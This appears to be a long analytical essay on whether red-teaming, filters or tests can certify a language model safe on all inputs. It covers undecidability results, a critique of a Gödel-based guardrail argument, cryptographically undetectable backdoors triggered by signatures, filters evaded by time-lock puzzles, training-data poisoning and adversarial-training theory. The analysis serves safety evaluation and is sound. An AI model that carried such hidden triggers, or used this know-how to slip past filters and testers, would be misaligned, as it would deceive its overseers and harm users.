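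*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives an explicit length C such that two fixed-precision transformers agree on all strings if they agree on every string of up to C symbols. One could be a reference model that is harmless by construction. The argument resembles the one for small automata. A transformer of this kind adds to its record of the text and never erases anything, so an automaton that compares the two models never returns to a state it has left. If some string makes the models disagree, we can delete every symbol that left the state unchanged, and the remaining string still makes them disagree. That string is no longer than the longest path through the automaton.

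C is the smaller of two expressions. One has as a factor the number of values that the arithmetic can represent, raised to a power one greater than the width of an attention head. (A head is one of several attention steps that a transformer runs in parallel.) With 16-bit numbers and heads of width 64, this factor alone is about 10³¹³. The other expression grows very quickly with the vocabulary and the number of layers. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are too large to give realistic numbers. Their transformers also lack positional encodings, which most language models use to represent each token's position in the text.

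A version of this result also holds for random tests. Suppose two models disagree on at most a share ε of random strings of up to K symbols, where K is at least roughly the size of the alphabet times C. Then they disagree on less than 3ε of random strings at every greater maximum length. So if failures are rare on shorter inputs, they are also rare on longer ones, but these inputs are uniformly random strings, which for a language model means gibberish.

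Henry and colleagues trained small transformers on simple pattern-recognition tasks and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. Using longer training strings often greatly reduced the number of examples the models needed. This could be a reason for a tester to spend part of the budget on long inputs, although the experiments were about learning, not the search for rare failures.

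### One trained model with a finite window

These are all worst-case results about classes of models. Undecidability rules out an algorithm that works for every model in the class, but, as *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out, such limits "do not make every individual instance unsolvable". For example, a transformer whose last layer ignores its input and always refuses can be proved safe in one line.

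A deployed model also has a finite context window, and the length of that window is a safe test length because the model cannot take a longer input. The remaining difficulty is the number of inputs. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) analyses this case for transformers that read a whole text and either accept or reject it. For the expressive class in the paper, the emptiness problem (whether a transformer rejects every text) is undecidable without a length limit. With a limit of n symbols, an algorithm can always decide it by trying every text up to that length.

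For that expressive class, deciding whether a harmful input of at most n symbols exists is NP-complete when running time is measured against n. Anyone who has a harmful input can confirm it quickly by running the model, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Fixed-width arithmetic makes the problem decidable even without a length limit, though it remains very hard in the worst case. Sälzer and colleagues note that their undecidability result does not rule out incomplete methods, such as a verifier that sometimes gives no answer.

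Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces the enormous counters that the worst cases depend on. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact constructions. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters, which may be easier to verify.

Experiments suggest, however, that trained transformers behave differently on longer inputs. Yang and colleagues cite work in which models with up to three billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but failed on 20-digit ones. In other experiments, models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols still worked at 150, but their performance always broke down at some greater length. So the theorems don't make short tests worthless for a particular chatbot, but good behaviour on short prompts may not continue on long ones.

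### Prompts as programs

Unlike the models considered so far, which read a text and give a verdict, a chatbot also writes text and can use it as working memory. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that this makes prompting Turing-complete, meaning that a single fixed-size transformer can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt.

The prompt contains a program, written as a list of instructions such as "move left", "write 1" and "if this cell is 0, jump to instruction 7". The transformer carries them out one at a time and records each step in its output. It attends to that record to find the current state of the memory. The construction needs exact arithmetic and an output of unlimited length.

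No filter for this transformer is perfect. For any program, we can write a prompt that tells the model to run it and then print a certain forbidden sentence. The model prints the sentence if and only if the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops. So any filter that always reaches a decision must let some harmful prompts through or block some harmless ones.

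Limiting the output's length removes this obstacle, because the filter could then run the model and inspect the complete answer. We also can't infer much from Turing-completeness about how useful an attack would be. The right prompt will make Qiu and colleagues' transformer print any given text, including instructions for a weapon, but the prompt may have to contain those instructions already.

### Does Gödel's theorem defeat every guardrail?

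Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes the much stronger claim that every set of guardrails will let some harmful prompt through. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, publicised the result in June 2026, quoting Vassilev as saying that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". If the proof established this, nobody could truthfully certify a guarded model as safe on every input.

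The proof adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent, mechanically listed set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev starts with a policy and the set Γ of all prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". This set is infinite, since anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence. Vassilev then introduces a checker, a procedure that accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof. By the theorem, for every checker there is a true statement for which it accepts no proof.

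That statement concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Vassilev's statement is "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt in Γ.

Let n be one million, and suppose the checker accepts a proof that, for some x, every program that prints x is longer than n bits. We could then write a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds one of this kind that the checker accepts, and prints the x from that proof. Writing "one million" takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program, including the checker, has a fixed length of, say, 100,000 bits. The whole program is then only 100,020 bits long, which contradicts the proof it found.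 A checker that accepts only truths can therefore never accept such a proof. But the statement is true of infinitely many prompts, because Γ contains infinitely many prompts and there are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits.

The argument is valid up to this point, and Gregory Chaitin published its general form in 1974. But it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". The unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter doesn't need that information. Every x in the proof also belongs to Γ, so the policy blocks it by definition.

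To reach the conclusion, Vassilev would have to show that some harmful prompt cannot be proved harmful, that the guardrails let through whatever they cannot prove harmful, and that the model then complies. The proof shows none of this. A developer could instead design the guardrails to block every prompt they cannot prove harmless.

A filter that blocks everything is a counterexample to Vassilev's conclusion. Γ then contains every string, so it is infinite and the proof applies unchanged. The checker still can't confirm the complexity of most prompts, but no prompt reaches the model. Even if Vassilev had useful guardrails in mind, the proof doesn't assume that they let anything through, so it can't establish a conclusion that is false when they block everything. The argument from Turing's theorem avoids this problem because it allows for a filter that is safe but blocks harmless prompts.

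Vassilev also states the theorem for models with a finite context window, where it has a further problem. Every prompt has a program that prints it, so once n is well above the length of the window in bits, the statement is false for every x. Only finitely many statements of this kind are therefore true, and a checker could store them all in a table. Chaitin's argument doesn't rule out such a checker, because a search program that included the table would be longer than n. Similarly, a list of every harmful prompt that fits in the window would be a finite guardrail. Nobody could compile it because it would be too long, not because of incompleteness.

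The same gap appears in a follow-up, Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026). Let x be a record of one input and the system's output, and let P(x) mean that x complies with a policy. Hasan proves that for large n, no sound verifier can prove the combined statement "P(x), and the complexity of x is greater than n". Hasan concludes from this that no verifier can certify all the complex records that comply.

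But the combined statement is unprovable because its second half is unprovable. If the policy is that the output must be the word "no", we can prove compliance by reading the output, however random the input is. Hasan later recommends that systems attach a proof of P(x) to each output, which would be impossible if P(x) were the unprovable part.

Published rebuttals of Vassilev's argument are hard to find. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeats the claim without criticism.

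Vassilev's practical advice is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails when one succeeds, and plan for quick recovery. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This advice is based on the ambiguity of language and on experience, not on the theorem. A request to explain how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

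## Can a harmful input exist that no affordable attacker can find?

With unlimited time, an attacker could find every harmful prompt that fits in a chatbot's context window, but real attackers have limited time. Cryptographers call an attacker efficient if it runs in polynomial time, and a probability negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem size grows. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models have harmful inputs that every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of finding. Exhaustive search would still find these inputs, so the difficulty does not come from undecidability.

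### Inputs that need a signature

A digital signature is a string that shows who wrote a message. The writer makes signatures with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check them. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly make a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of their choice.

Suppose signatures are 256 bits long and each message has exactly one valid signature. An attacker who makes 10¹⁸ guesses has a chance of about 10⁻⁵⁹ of finding the signature for a given message. Better methods than guessing may exist, but a scheme is secure only if every efficient method has a negligible chance of success. So in a secure scheme, valid signatures exist and are easy to recognise, but an outsider using any efficient method has almost no chance of finding one.

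*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses signatures to hide inputs in a model. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company returns a model that passes every test of accuracy, but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. This hidden mechanism is called a backdoor.

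"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. It proves that any training procedure then has a backdoored version whose model behaves differently from the original on some inputs. Every ordinary input has one of these close to it, but no efficient tester with query access can find even one. Being shown some of them doesn't help a tester find others. For example, a bank that has caught ten doctored applications is no closer to finding an eleventh.

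Reading the altered model's full description doesn't make these inputs easier to find. But a reader might notice that the model checks signatures and refuse to use it. For some simple networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester can tell whether the network has a backdoor, even with access to all the weights. That proof needs a stronger assumption, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

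### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the same efficient tester, with the same random choices, tests a model that is safe on every input and a copy with harmful inputs hidden in this way. The tester gets the same answers from both, and so makes the same queries, until it submits an input on which they differ. By the theorem, it has a negligible chance δ of ever doing so. So if the tester passes the safe model with probability 0.99, it passes the altered one with probability at least 0.99 − δ.

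By Kaur's test, a clean result is then no evidence that the tester has the safe model, because it is almost exactly as likely with either model. This holds whether the attacker policy is a list of prompts or a trained model that adapts to every answer, because the theorem covers every efficient procedure. More computation doesn't help either, unless it is enough to break the signature scheme.

It would be false to conclude from a failed search that the altered model has no harmful inputs, but other conclusions can still be true. Its harmful inputs are extremely rare among ordinary ones, so a random sample that finds none is not misleading about their frequency. They are also hard for an outsider to find.

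The theorem still allows certificates that don't depend on search. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a form of randomized smoothing neutralises any backdoor that relies on changes to the input much smaller than the added noise. The bank can do this without trusting the model, because the guarantee comes from the smoothing. But a company that knows the noise level in advance can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

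### Filters weaker than the model

Developers often place a filter in front of a model, typically a smaller and cheaper program that reads each prompt and blocks the harmful ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no such filter works. Take any source of innocent prompts with enough variety. There is a model, and a second source of prompts about as fast as the first, such that

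- prompts from the second source make the model produce harmful output, and
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell the two sources apart.

The filter must therefore let harmful prompts through or block innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a set number of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The best-known kind uses repeated squaring. For example, the solver might start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder on division by 77 each time. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder on division by 6 × 10, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16 directly. When the number has hundreds of digits, there is no known shortcut without its factors. A model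 with enough time can therefore solve a puzzle that a filter with much less time can't.

The theorem covers only filters that are much faster than the model, which is a strong condition. If the model takes t steps, the filter's running time must be well below tᵉ, for some exponent e less than one that the theorem doesn't specify. If e were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the filter would have far fewer than a million. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a developer who uses a second copy of the model as a filter. Ball and colleagues extend the theorem to every polynomial-time filter, including ones slower than the model, but only when the model has a secret key that helps the attacker.

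In these results, the attacker can easily write harmful prompts that are hard for a filter to recognise. A filter's approval therefore does not certify that a prompt is safe.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, extend this work to filters that inspect a model's answers. They compare each filter with an ideal one that deletes every harmful answer and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. They state that, if one-way functions exist, then for some models every efficient filter with query access stays at least a fixed distance from this ideal. They only sketch the proof.

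They also argue that if safety training has made harmful answers less likely but not impossible, a filter limited to q queries per prompt can't reduce the rate of such answers to zero. The argument holds only if the filter must choose among the model's own answers, since a filter that always returned the same refusal would never give a harmful one. The guaranteed minimum rate can still be tiny. If every answer had an independent 24 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that 16 answers were all harmful would be about one in eight billion.

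Their measured rates are much higher. For the largest model they tested, harmful answers fell from 24 per cent with one query to 12 per cent with 16 and 9 per cent with 64. Dutt and colleagues describe this as levelling off, although the last step still removed a quarter of the remaining harmful answers. They identified harm by keywords and don't present the rates as definitive lower bounds. The most likely explanation for the remaining harm seems to be that some prompts nearly always drew an answer that counted as harmful, or that the filters couldn't detect what the keywords flagged, neither of which requires cryptography.

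### If nobody can find the input, does it matter?

One could argue that an input nobody can find will harm nobody, so requiring safety on every input is too demanding and we should accept a model whose failures can't be found. Some researchers have treated hidden failures as a kind of defence. Goldwasser and colleagues mention earlier work by Garg and others, who used signatures to construct "computationally robust" classifiers. These classifiers have adversarial inputs, but no efficient attacker can find them.

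The loan company is the clearest counterexample. It has the key, so it can produce a harmful input whenever it likes and sell that service to applicants. A red team without the key can test only what outsiders can do, so its results don't rule out an attack by the supplier, a dishonest employee or anyone who has stolen the key.

Harm can also occur without a malicious key holder. Suppose a model gives dangerous financial advice only when its input contains a central bank's signed announcement that a certain large bank has failed. Testers can't forge the signature, so they never see the bad advice. If the bank fails, the central bank publishes the announcement, and thousands of customers paste it into the chatbot without searching for a harmful input. The reply holds only if the whole world can't feasibly produce the input, including people who hold secrets that the testers lack and events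 that the testers can't stage. Chance is less of a worry, since nobody will type a valid 256-bit signature by accident.

An input that is out of reach today may also become easy to find. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they are able to. An attacker could similarly keep a copy of a model's weights and wait for faster computers or better algorithms. The attack is useful only if someone still relies on the model by then. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights it has published.

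So the reply is sound if nobody holds a key, nothing else will produce the input, and the model is retired before the search becomes feasible. These conditions may well hold for a particular model, but querying the model can't establish any of them.

### Safety against every efficient attacker

Cryptographers accept a weaker property than the universal claim. Nobody proves that a forged signature doesn't exist, because it does. They argue instead that no affordable attacker will produce one. The corresponding property for a model is that

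for every attacker that runs for at most T steps, the probability that it finds an x with Bad(x) is at most δ.

This allows harmful inputs to exist, so it is weaker than the universal claim. But it is much stronger than the usual red-teaming result, which covers only the attackers that someone ran.

If a particular model has a harmful input, then some one-line program prints it, and that program is an efficient attacker. The definition's "for every attacker" includes this program even if nobody knows which one it is. Cryptographers avoid this problem by choosing the key at random after fixing the attacker, so that no attacker can have the answer built in. For a trained model, the randomness would have to come from the training process, and δ would describe that process rather than one finished model.

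Cryptographers establish such a property by proving that any successful attacker could be used to solve a problem they believe is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem works this way, because a tester who found an input on which the altered and original models differ would have forged a signature. If the original model was safe, finding a harmful input for the altered one is therefore provably as hard as forging a signature. This is a better guarantee against outsiders than any red team has given an ordinary chatbot. No comparable proof exists for ordinary chatbots, and attackers regularly find failures in them with modest effort.

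The belief that a problem is hard also depends on failed searches. But many experts have attacked the same few public problems, often for decades, while a new model gets a few weeks of testing from a few teams.

### The discoveries of December 2026

Even that kind of evidence can be overturned. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name the affected schemes or describe the methods, but they said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

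Tsai reports that Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used families of cryptography. His advice is the best public clue to what the new methods affect. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, as does the time-lock puzzle in Ball and colleagues' formal proof. If the new methods can factor such numbers quickly, a filter could use the same shortcut as the puzzle's maker, and that proof would no longer apply. The general result might still hold, because other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems. Nobody outside the group that knows the details can yet say whether the new methods affect factoring.

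Goldwasser and colleagues' main theorem is safer because it needs only some one-way function to exist, and breaking RSA wouldn't rule out the others. But if an actual backdoor used RSA signatures, anyone with the new methods might be able to forge a signature and find the harmful inputs that every earlier tester had missed.

The backdoors that no efficient tester can detect even from the weights depend on unstructured lattices. The joint statement says that the new weaknesses are unrelated to lattice papers that Anthropic released in November. Those papers contain a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, the attack is far from practical. Anthropic reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG thinks that other findings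 in the papers strengthen the case for relying on unstructured lattices.

### Does ordinary training hide inputs like this?

Ball and colleagues concede that their models may behave in contrived ways, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses have caused real losses. In 2016, for example, an attacker took more than 60 million dollars from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw once dismissed as a theoretical edge case. The objection has little force when the model comes from an untrusted supplier, who can contrive whatever it likes. It matters more for an honest developer who wants to know whether ordinary training could produce such a model by accident.

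Most of the known constructions are very different from ordinary training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 backdoors that can't be detected by reading the weights apply only to single-layer networks whose weights are drawn from a known random distribution. Later work extends them to language models but relies on a cryptographic tool that is still impractical.

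*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) provides the best evidence that harmful inputs could arise naturally that no efficient search would find. It studies networks whose first layer compresses the input using fixed random weights, and whose other layers can't stretch or shrink distances too much. Because of the compression, some very different inputs must produce almost the same output. Under standard lattice assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find such a pair, even when the developer trained the network honestly. However, the result is about collisions rather than harmful outputs, and language models normally train their first layer instead of leaving it random.

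*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason for optimism about backdoors that an attacker plants only by labelling training examples according to a secret rule. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model this way.

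Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. One secret rule depended on a single position in the sequence, and the other mixed all 16. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the simple rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent. On the mixed rule, both sides did no better than guessing.

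The result doesn't cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights or plants through the randomness of training. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which is what an attacker policy is meant to find. A model could easily learn a 20-token password from examples in training and still pass every test that relies on queries alone, because the password is practically impossible to guess.

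Access to the weights can help with such passwords. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the backdoor responded only when a prompt contained every string in a secret set of up to ten. The defender started with no examples and used an existing tool to work out likely triggers from the model. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than a defender who knew the correct labels. With three to eight, it typically needed about three times as many. Some runs failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten.

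## What does resisting an attacker prove in learning theory?

After testing a model, developers usually train it to resist the attacks that succeeded, then attack it again, often until the attacks stop working. This is called adversarial training, and learning theorists have asked what the model's resistance proves once the attacks fail.

### Replacing a maximum with an attacker

Let f be a classifier, x an input with correct label y, and U(x) its perturbation set, the changed versions of x that an attacker may submit. For an image, U(x) might contain every picture in which no pixel differs by more than a small amount. For a harmful request, it might contain the request followed by any 20 tokens, with "refuse" as the correct label. The loss is 1 if f gets the label wrong and 0 otherwise. Ideally, training would solve

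min over f of the average over (x, y) of max over z in U(x) of loss(f(z), y).

The inner maximum is 1 if f is wrong on at least one permitted version of x. So if the average over the training examples is zero, f is right on every permitted version of every training example.

Computing the maximum can mean searching the whole of U(x), and there are 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. Developers therefore substitute an attacker policy A, which takes the classifier and an example and returns one member of U(x). The objective becomes

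min over f of the average over (x, y) of loss(f(A(f, x, y)), y).

Uesato and colleagues defined obscurity as the average amount by which the loss on A's choice falls short of the maximum. Obscurity matters more in training than in a single test, because training can lower the new objective either by removing failures or by leaving them on inputs A doesn't try. Suppose U(x) has 1,000 members and A only tries the same ten. A model that handles all 1,000 and a model that handles only those ten both have a loss of zero, so the objective doesn't favor the model that handles all 1,000.

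If training succeeds completely, A can't fool the model on the training examples. The gap between what A finds and the true maximum remains unknown, because measuring it would require the computation that A replaced.

### Two measures of flexibility

The model also has to resist attacks on new examples. According to *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026), adversarially trained models overfit severely in experiments, resisting attacks on their training data but not on new data. How well resistance carries over to new data depends partly on how flexible the class of candidate models is.

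Theorists measure the flexibility of a class of filters in two ways, which give very different values even for a very simple class. Suppose every message has a risk score from 1 to 1,024, and a filter flags messages that score t or more. There are 1,024 such filters, one for each threshold t.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Some thresholds flag a message with a score of 500 and others pass it, so the filters can label one message both ways. But no threshold flags a score of 300 and passes a score of 700, so the filters can't label two messages in all four ways, and their VC dimension is 1.

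The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner. The opponent presents inputs one at a time, the learner guesses each label, and the opponent then announces the correct one. At least one classifier in the class must agree with all the announced labels. With the threshold filters, the opponent starts with a score in the middle and declares the guess wrong, whatever it was. Half of the thresholds remain possible, so the opponent can repeat this until it has forced ten mistakes, which makes the Littlestone dimension 10. If scores can be any real number, the opponent can continue forever and the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1.

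Without an attacker, learning a classifier with an error rate of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, takes a number of random examples of the order of

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where d is the VC dimension and some classifier in the class makes no errors. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that the same order of examples is enough against an attacker, whatever the perturbation set, as long as the learner knows it. Montasser had independently reached the same bound slightly earlier.

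An exact solution to the min–max problem can still fail on new inputs, however many examples the learner has, even for some classes with a VC dimension of 1. The successful methods train many models, each on a random selection of the examples, and take a majority vote. Almost every new input may have a permitted version that fools a given model, but for most inputs, no single version fools a majority of the models.

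### An oracle that never misses

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that doesn't know U but can call an attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled example, a perfect attack oracle either returns a permitted version of the example that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists.

Their simplest algorithm calls the oracle on each training example in turn. Whenever the oracle returns a counterexample, the algorithm updates the classifier and moves on to the next example. It stops after a full pass without counterexamples. If some classifier in the class resists every permitted change, each counterexample counts as a mistake in the opponent's game, so a good learner meets at most as many as the Littlestone dimension, written lit. With 1,000 examples and lit = 10, the algorithm needs at most 11 passes,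 or 11,000 calls. The number of examples it needs is of the order of

(lit + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With confidence 1 − δ, the final classifier has no permitted counterexample on at least a 1 − ε fraction of new examples. This guarantee covers every member of U(x), even if U(x) is infinite. But that coverage comes from the oracle, which certified every training example during the last pass. The theorem extends those certificates to most new examples but doesn't help obtain them. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect oracle is generally intractable.

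Even a perfect oracle is enough only for classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, and thresholds on real-valued scores don't have one. The learner has to discover the perturbation set from the counterexamples, and there may be too many possible sets to tell apart, even if the learner knows the input distribution exactly. A more elaborate algorithm makes the number of examples independent of the Littlestone dimension, but the number of oracle calls still depends on it.

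The oracle must also search the whole region open to the attacker. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) consider an oracle that finds every error within a distance λ of an example, when the attacker can move up to ρ from it. They can construct robust learners when λ = ρ, but if λ is even slightly smaller, then for many classes no number of examples is enough without assumptions about the input distribution.

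### An attacker that sometimes misses

Practical attackers miss some failures. Montasser and colleagues prove two results that allow for this, again assuming that some classifier in the class resists every attack.

The first applies to a system that its developer can update after release. If the learner sees each successful attack with its correct label and updates the classifier, no attacker can succeed more than lit times, even by changing methods. With the 1,024 threshold filters, that means at most ten successes. But the theorem doesn't limit when they happen, so years without one don't show that the attacks are over. Each success is also a failure of a system in use, which may be acceptable if the system misses ten spam messages but not if it gives out ten sets of working instructions for a weapon.

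A developer can get a guarantee before release by running the attacker A during training. The algorithm replaces a classifier whenever A fools it, and releases the first one to survive a long enough run of attacks on fresh examples. If lit = 10, requiring 701 survivals in a row gives the developer 99 per cent confidence that A will fool the released classifier on at most 1 per cent of new examples. A classifier that A fools more than 1 per cent of the time would survive that run with probability below 0.0009. The algorithm tries at most 11 classifiers, so it releases such a classifier with probability below 0.01 and needs at most 7,711 attacks in total.

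In 2021, nobody had proved even this guarantee for ordinary adversarial training. But the guarantee covers only A, and only while A's behaviour stays the same. A stronger attacker may fool the released classifier far more often, as new attackers have done to Go programs and language models. Further attacks by A might not reveal the weakness.

### Random tests in place of a teacher

The perfect attack oracle is a variant of the equivalence query, which *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) analysed. A learner tries to identify an unknown set of strings, such as those that crash a program, by proposing a candidate set to a teacher. The teacher either confirms that the candidate is exactly right, which is a claim about every string, or returns a string that the candidate classifies wrongly.

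Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer such queries correctly, and suggested testing the candidate on random strings from some distribution D. If the candidate is right on all of them, the learner proceeds as though the teacher had said yes. A candidate that is wrong with probability greater than ε passes q tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. Since every new candidate is another chance for a bad one to pass, later candidates face more tests. The i-th one faces

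qᵢ = (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) / ε

tests, rounded up, and wrongly passes with probability at most δ/2ⁱ. These probabilities add up to at most δ. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the first candidate faces 530 tests and the tenth faces 1,154.

The accepted candidate is now "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that, with confidence 1 − δ, it is wrong on at most a fraction ε of strings drawn from D. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) makes the same substitution in program verification, so a verdict of "correct" there allows up to a fraction ε of exceptions.

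An example from Angluin shows how much weaker this is. Suppose the unknown set contains a single secret string of n bits. A learner that proposes one string at a time may need 2ⁿ − 1 equivalence queries, but the number of random tests it needs grows only in proportion to n. If the secret string never turns up in those tests, the learner can name any string it hasn't seen. That answer is approximately correct because both strings are rare under D, but it wouldn't help someone who needs the exact string, such as a password.

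In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) use equivalence queries to model systems that developers revise when users flag bad answers. They point out that the secret string is easy to find if the teacher chooses counterexamples at random. A wrong guess disagrees with the truth on only two strings, the guess and the secret, so each query reveals the secret with probability one half. However, this teacher samples only from the errors, so it must already have a way of finding them.

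### Hitting every simple failure

A large enough batch of random tests can rule out many possible failures at once. Call the set of inputs on which a model fails its bad region. Let H be a finite list of possible bad regions, each with probability at least ε under the test distribution. A batch of m independent tests misses a given region with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The probability that it misses at least one region on the list is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

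m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose H contains every region that has probability at least 0.0001 and a description of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such descriptions, so ln|H| is at most 693. For 99 per cent confidence, ln(1/δ) is 4.6. At that confidence, about 7 million random tests are enough to hit every region in H, even though H may contain about 10³⁰¹ regions.

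If the developer finishes the model before anyone draws the tests, only that model's bad region matters, and 46,052 tests without a failure rule out a failure rate of 0.0001 or more with the same confidence, however complicated the region is. A developer who reuses the same tests to train, patch and compare models needs the larger batch, because the final model's bad region may then depend on the tests. If the final model passes every test in that batch, its bad region can't be one of those on the list.

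The tests can miss a more complex bad region. For example, a model might pass all 7 million tests and fail on every other input. Describing its bad region means listing the tested inputs, which takes more than 100 billion bits for random prompts of 1,000 tokens, so the region isn't in H. Large models may be able to store this much detail. If we count every setting of 7 billion 16-bit weights as a possible description, the bound rises to about 8 × 10¹⁴ tests.

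Tests can miss a region of very low probability, however simple the region is. A 20-token password takes only about 332 bits to write down, but its probability among random strings of that length is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the bound for regions that small is about 7 × 10¹⁰² tests.

One can also restrict the models instead of the failures. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who changes a function's behaviour on one trigger input. The attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If the defender has unlimited computing power, the VC dimension of the function class essentially determines whether defence is possible. But under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes practical neural networks.

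### Attackers with a guarantee of their own

When an attacker finds no failures, we can therefore conclude that every input is safe only if we can limit the failures that might exist or prove that the attacker finds a failure whenever there is one.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, give such a proof for some simple classifiers. Suppose a classifier divides the plane with a straight line, and the perturbation set is a diamond centred on x. The attacker queries x and the diamond's four corners. If all five points have the same label, so do the infinitely many other points in the diamond, because a straight line can't divide the diamond without separating some of its corners.

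If the perturbation set is a disc, no finite number of queries is enough, because a line can always cut off a sliver of the disc that contains no tested point. A tester who accepts a small margin can instead query the corners of a polygon drawn around the disc. For a disc of radius 1, a regular polygon with 23 corners has every corner within 1.01 of the centre. If every corner has the same label as x, the whole disc is safe. If a corner has a different label, it is a failure no more than 1.01 from x.

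These proofs depend on the geometry of straight lines, not on a low VC dimension. Classifiers that flag exactly one point of the plane have a VC dimension of 1, compared with 3 for straight lines. But Ashtiani and colleagues show that no finite number of queries can certify them, even with a margin, because the flagged point could be any point the tester hasn't queried. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) attributes this kind of difficulty to the definition of a robust error, which says that there exists a counterexample nearby. Querying individual points can't in general settle whether one exists, but an oracle that answers exactly that question can.

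A probabilistic guarantee can also be enough. *Provable Advantage in Quantum PAC Learning* (2023) considers equivalence queries that may miss errors. While the learner's hypothesis is still far from the truth, each independent attempt finds an error with probability at least p, so repeating the query makes up for the misses. If p is 0.1, the chance that 44 attempts all miss is below 1 per cent. A red team could use the same calculation, but it would need a value of p that holds for every unsafe model it wants to rule out, including models with flaws that nobody has thought of. For the backdoored models that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, p is negligible for every efficient attacker without the key.

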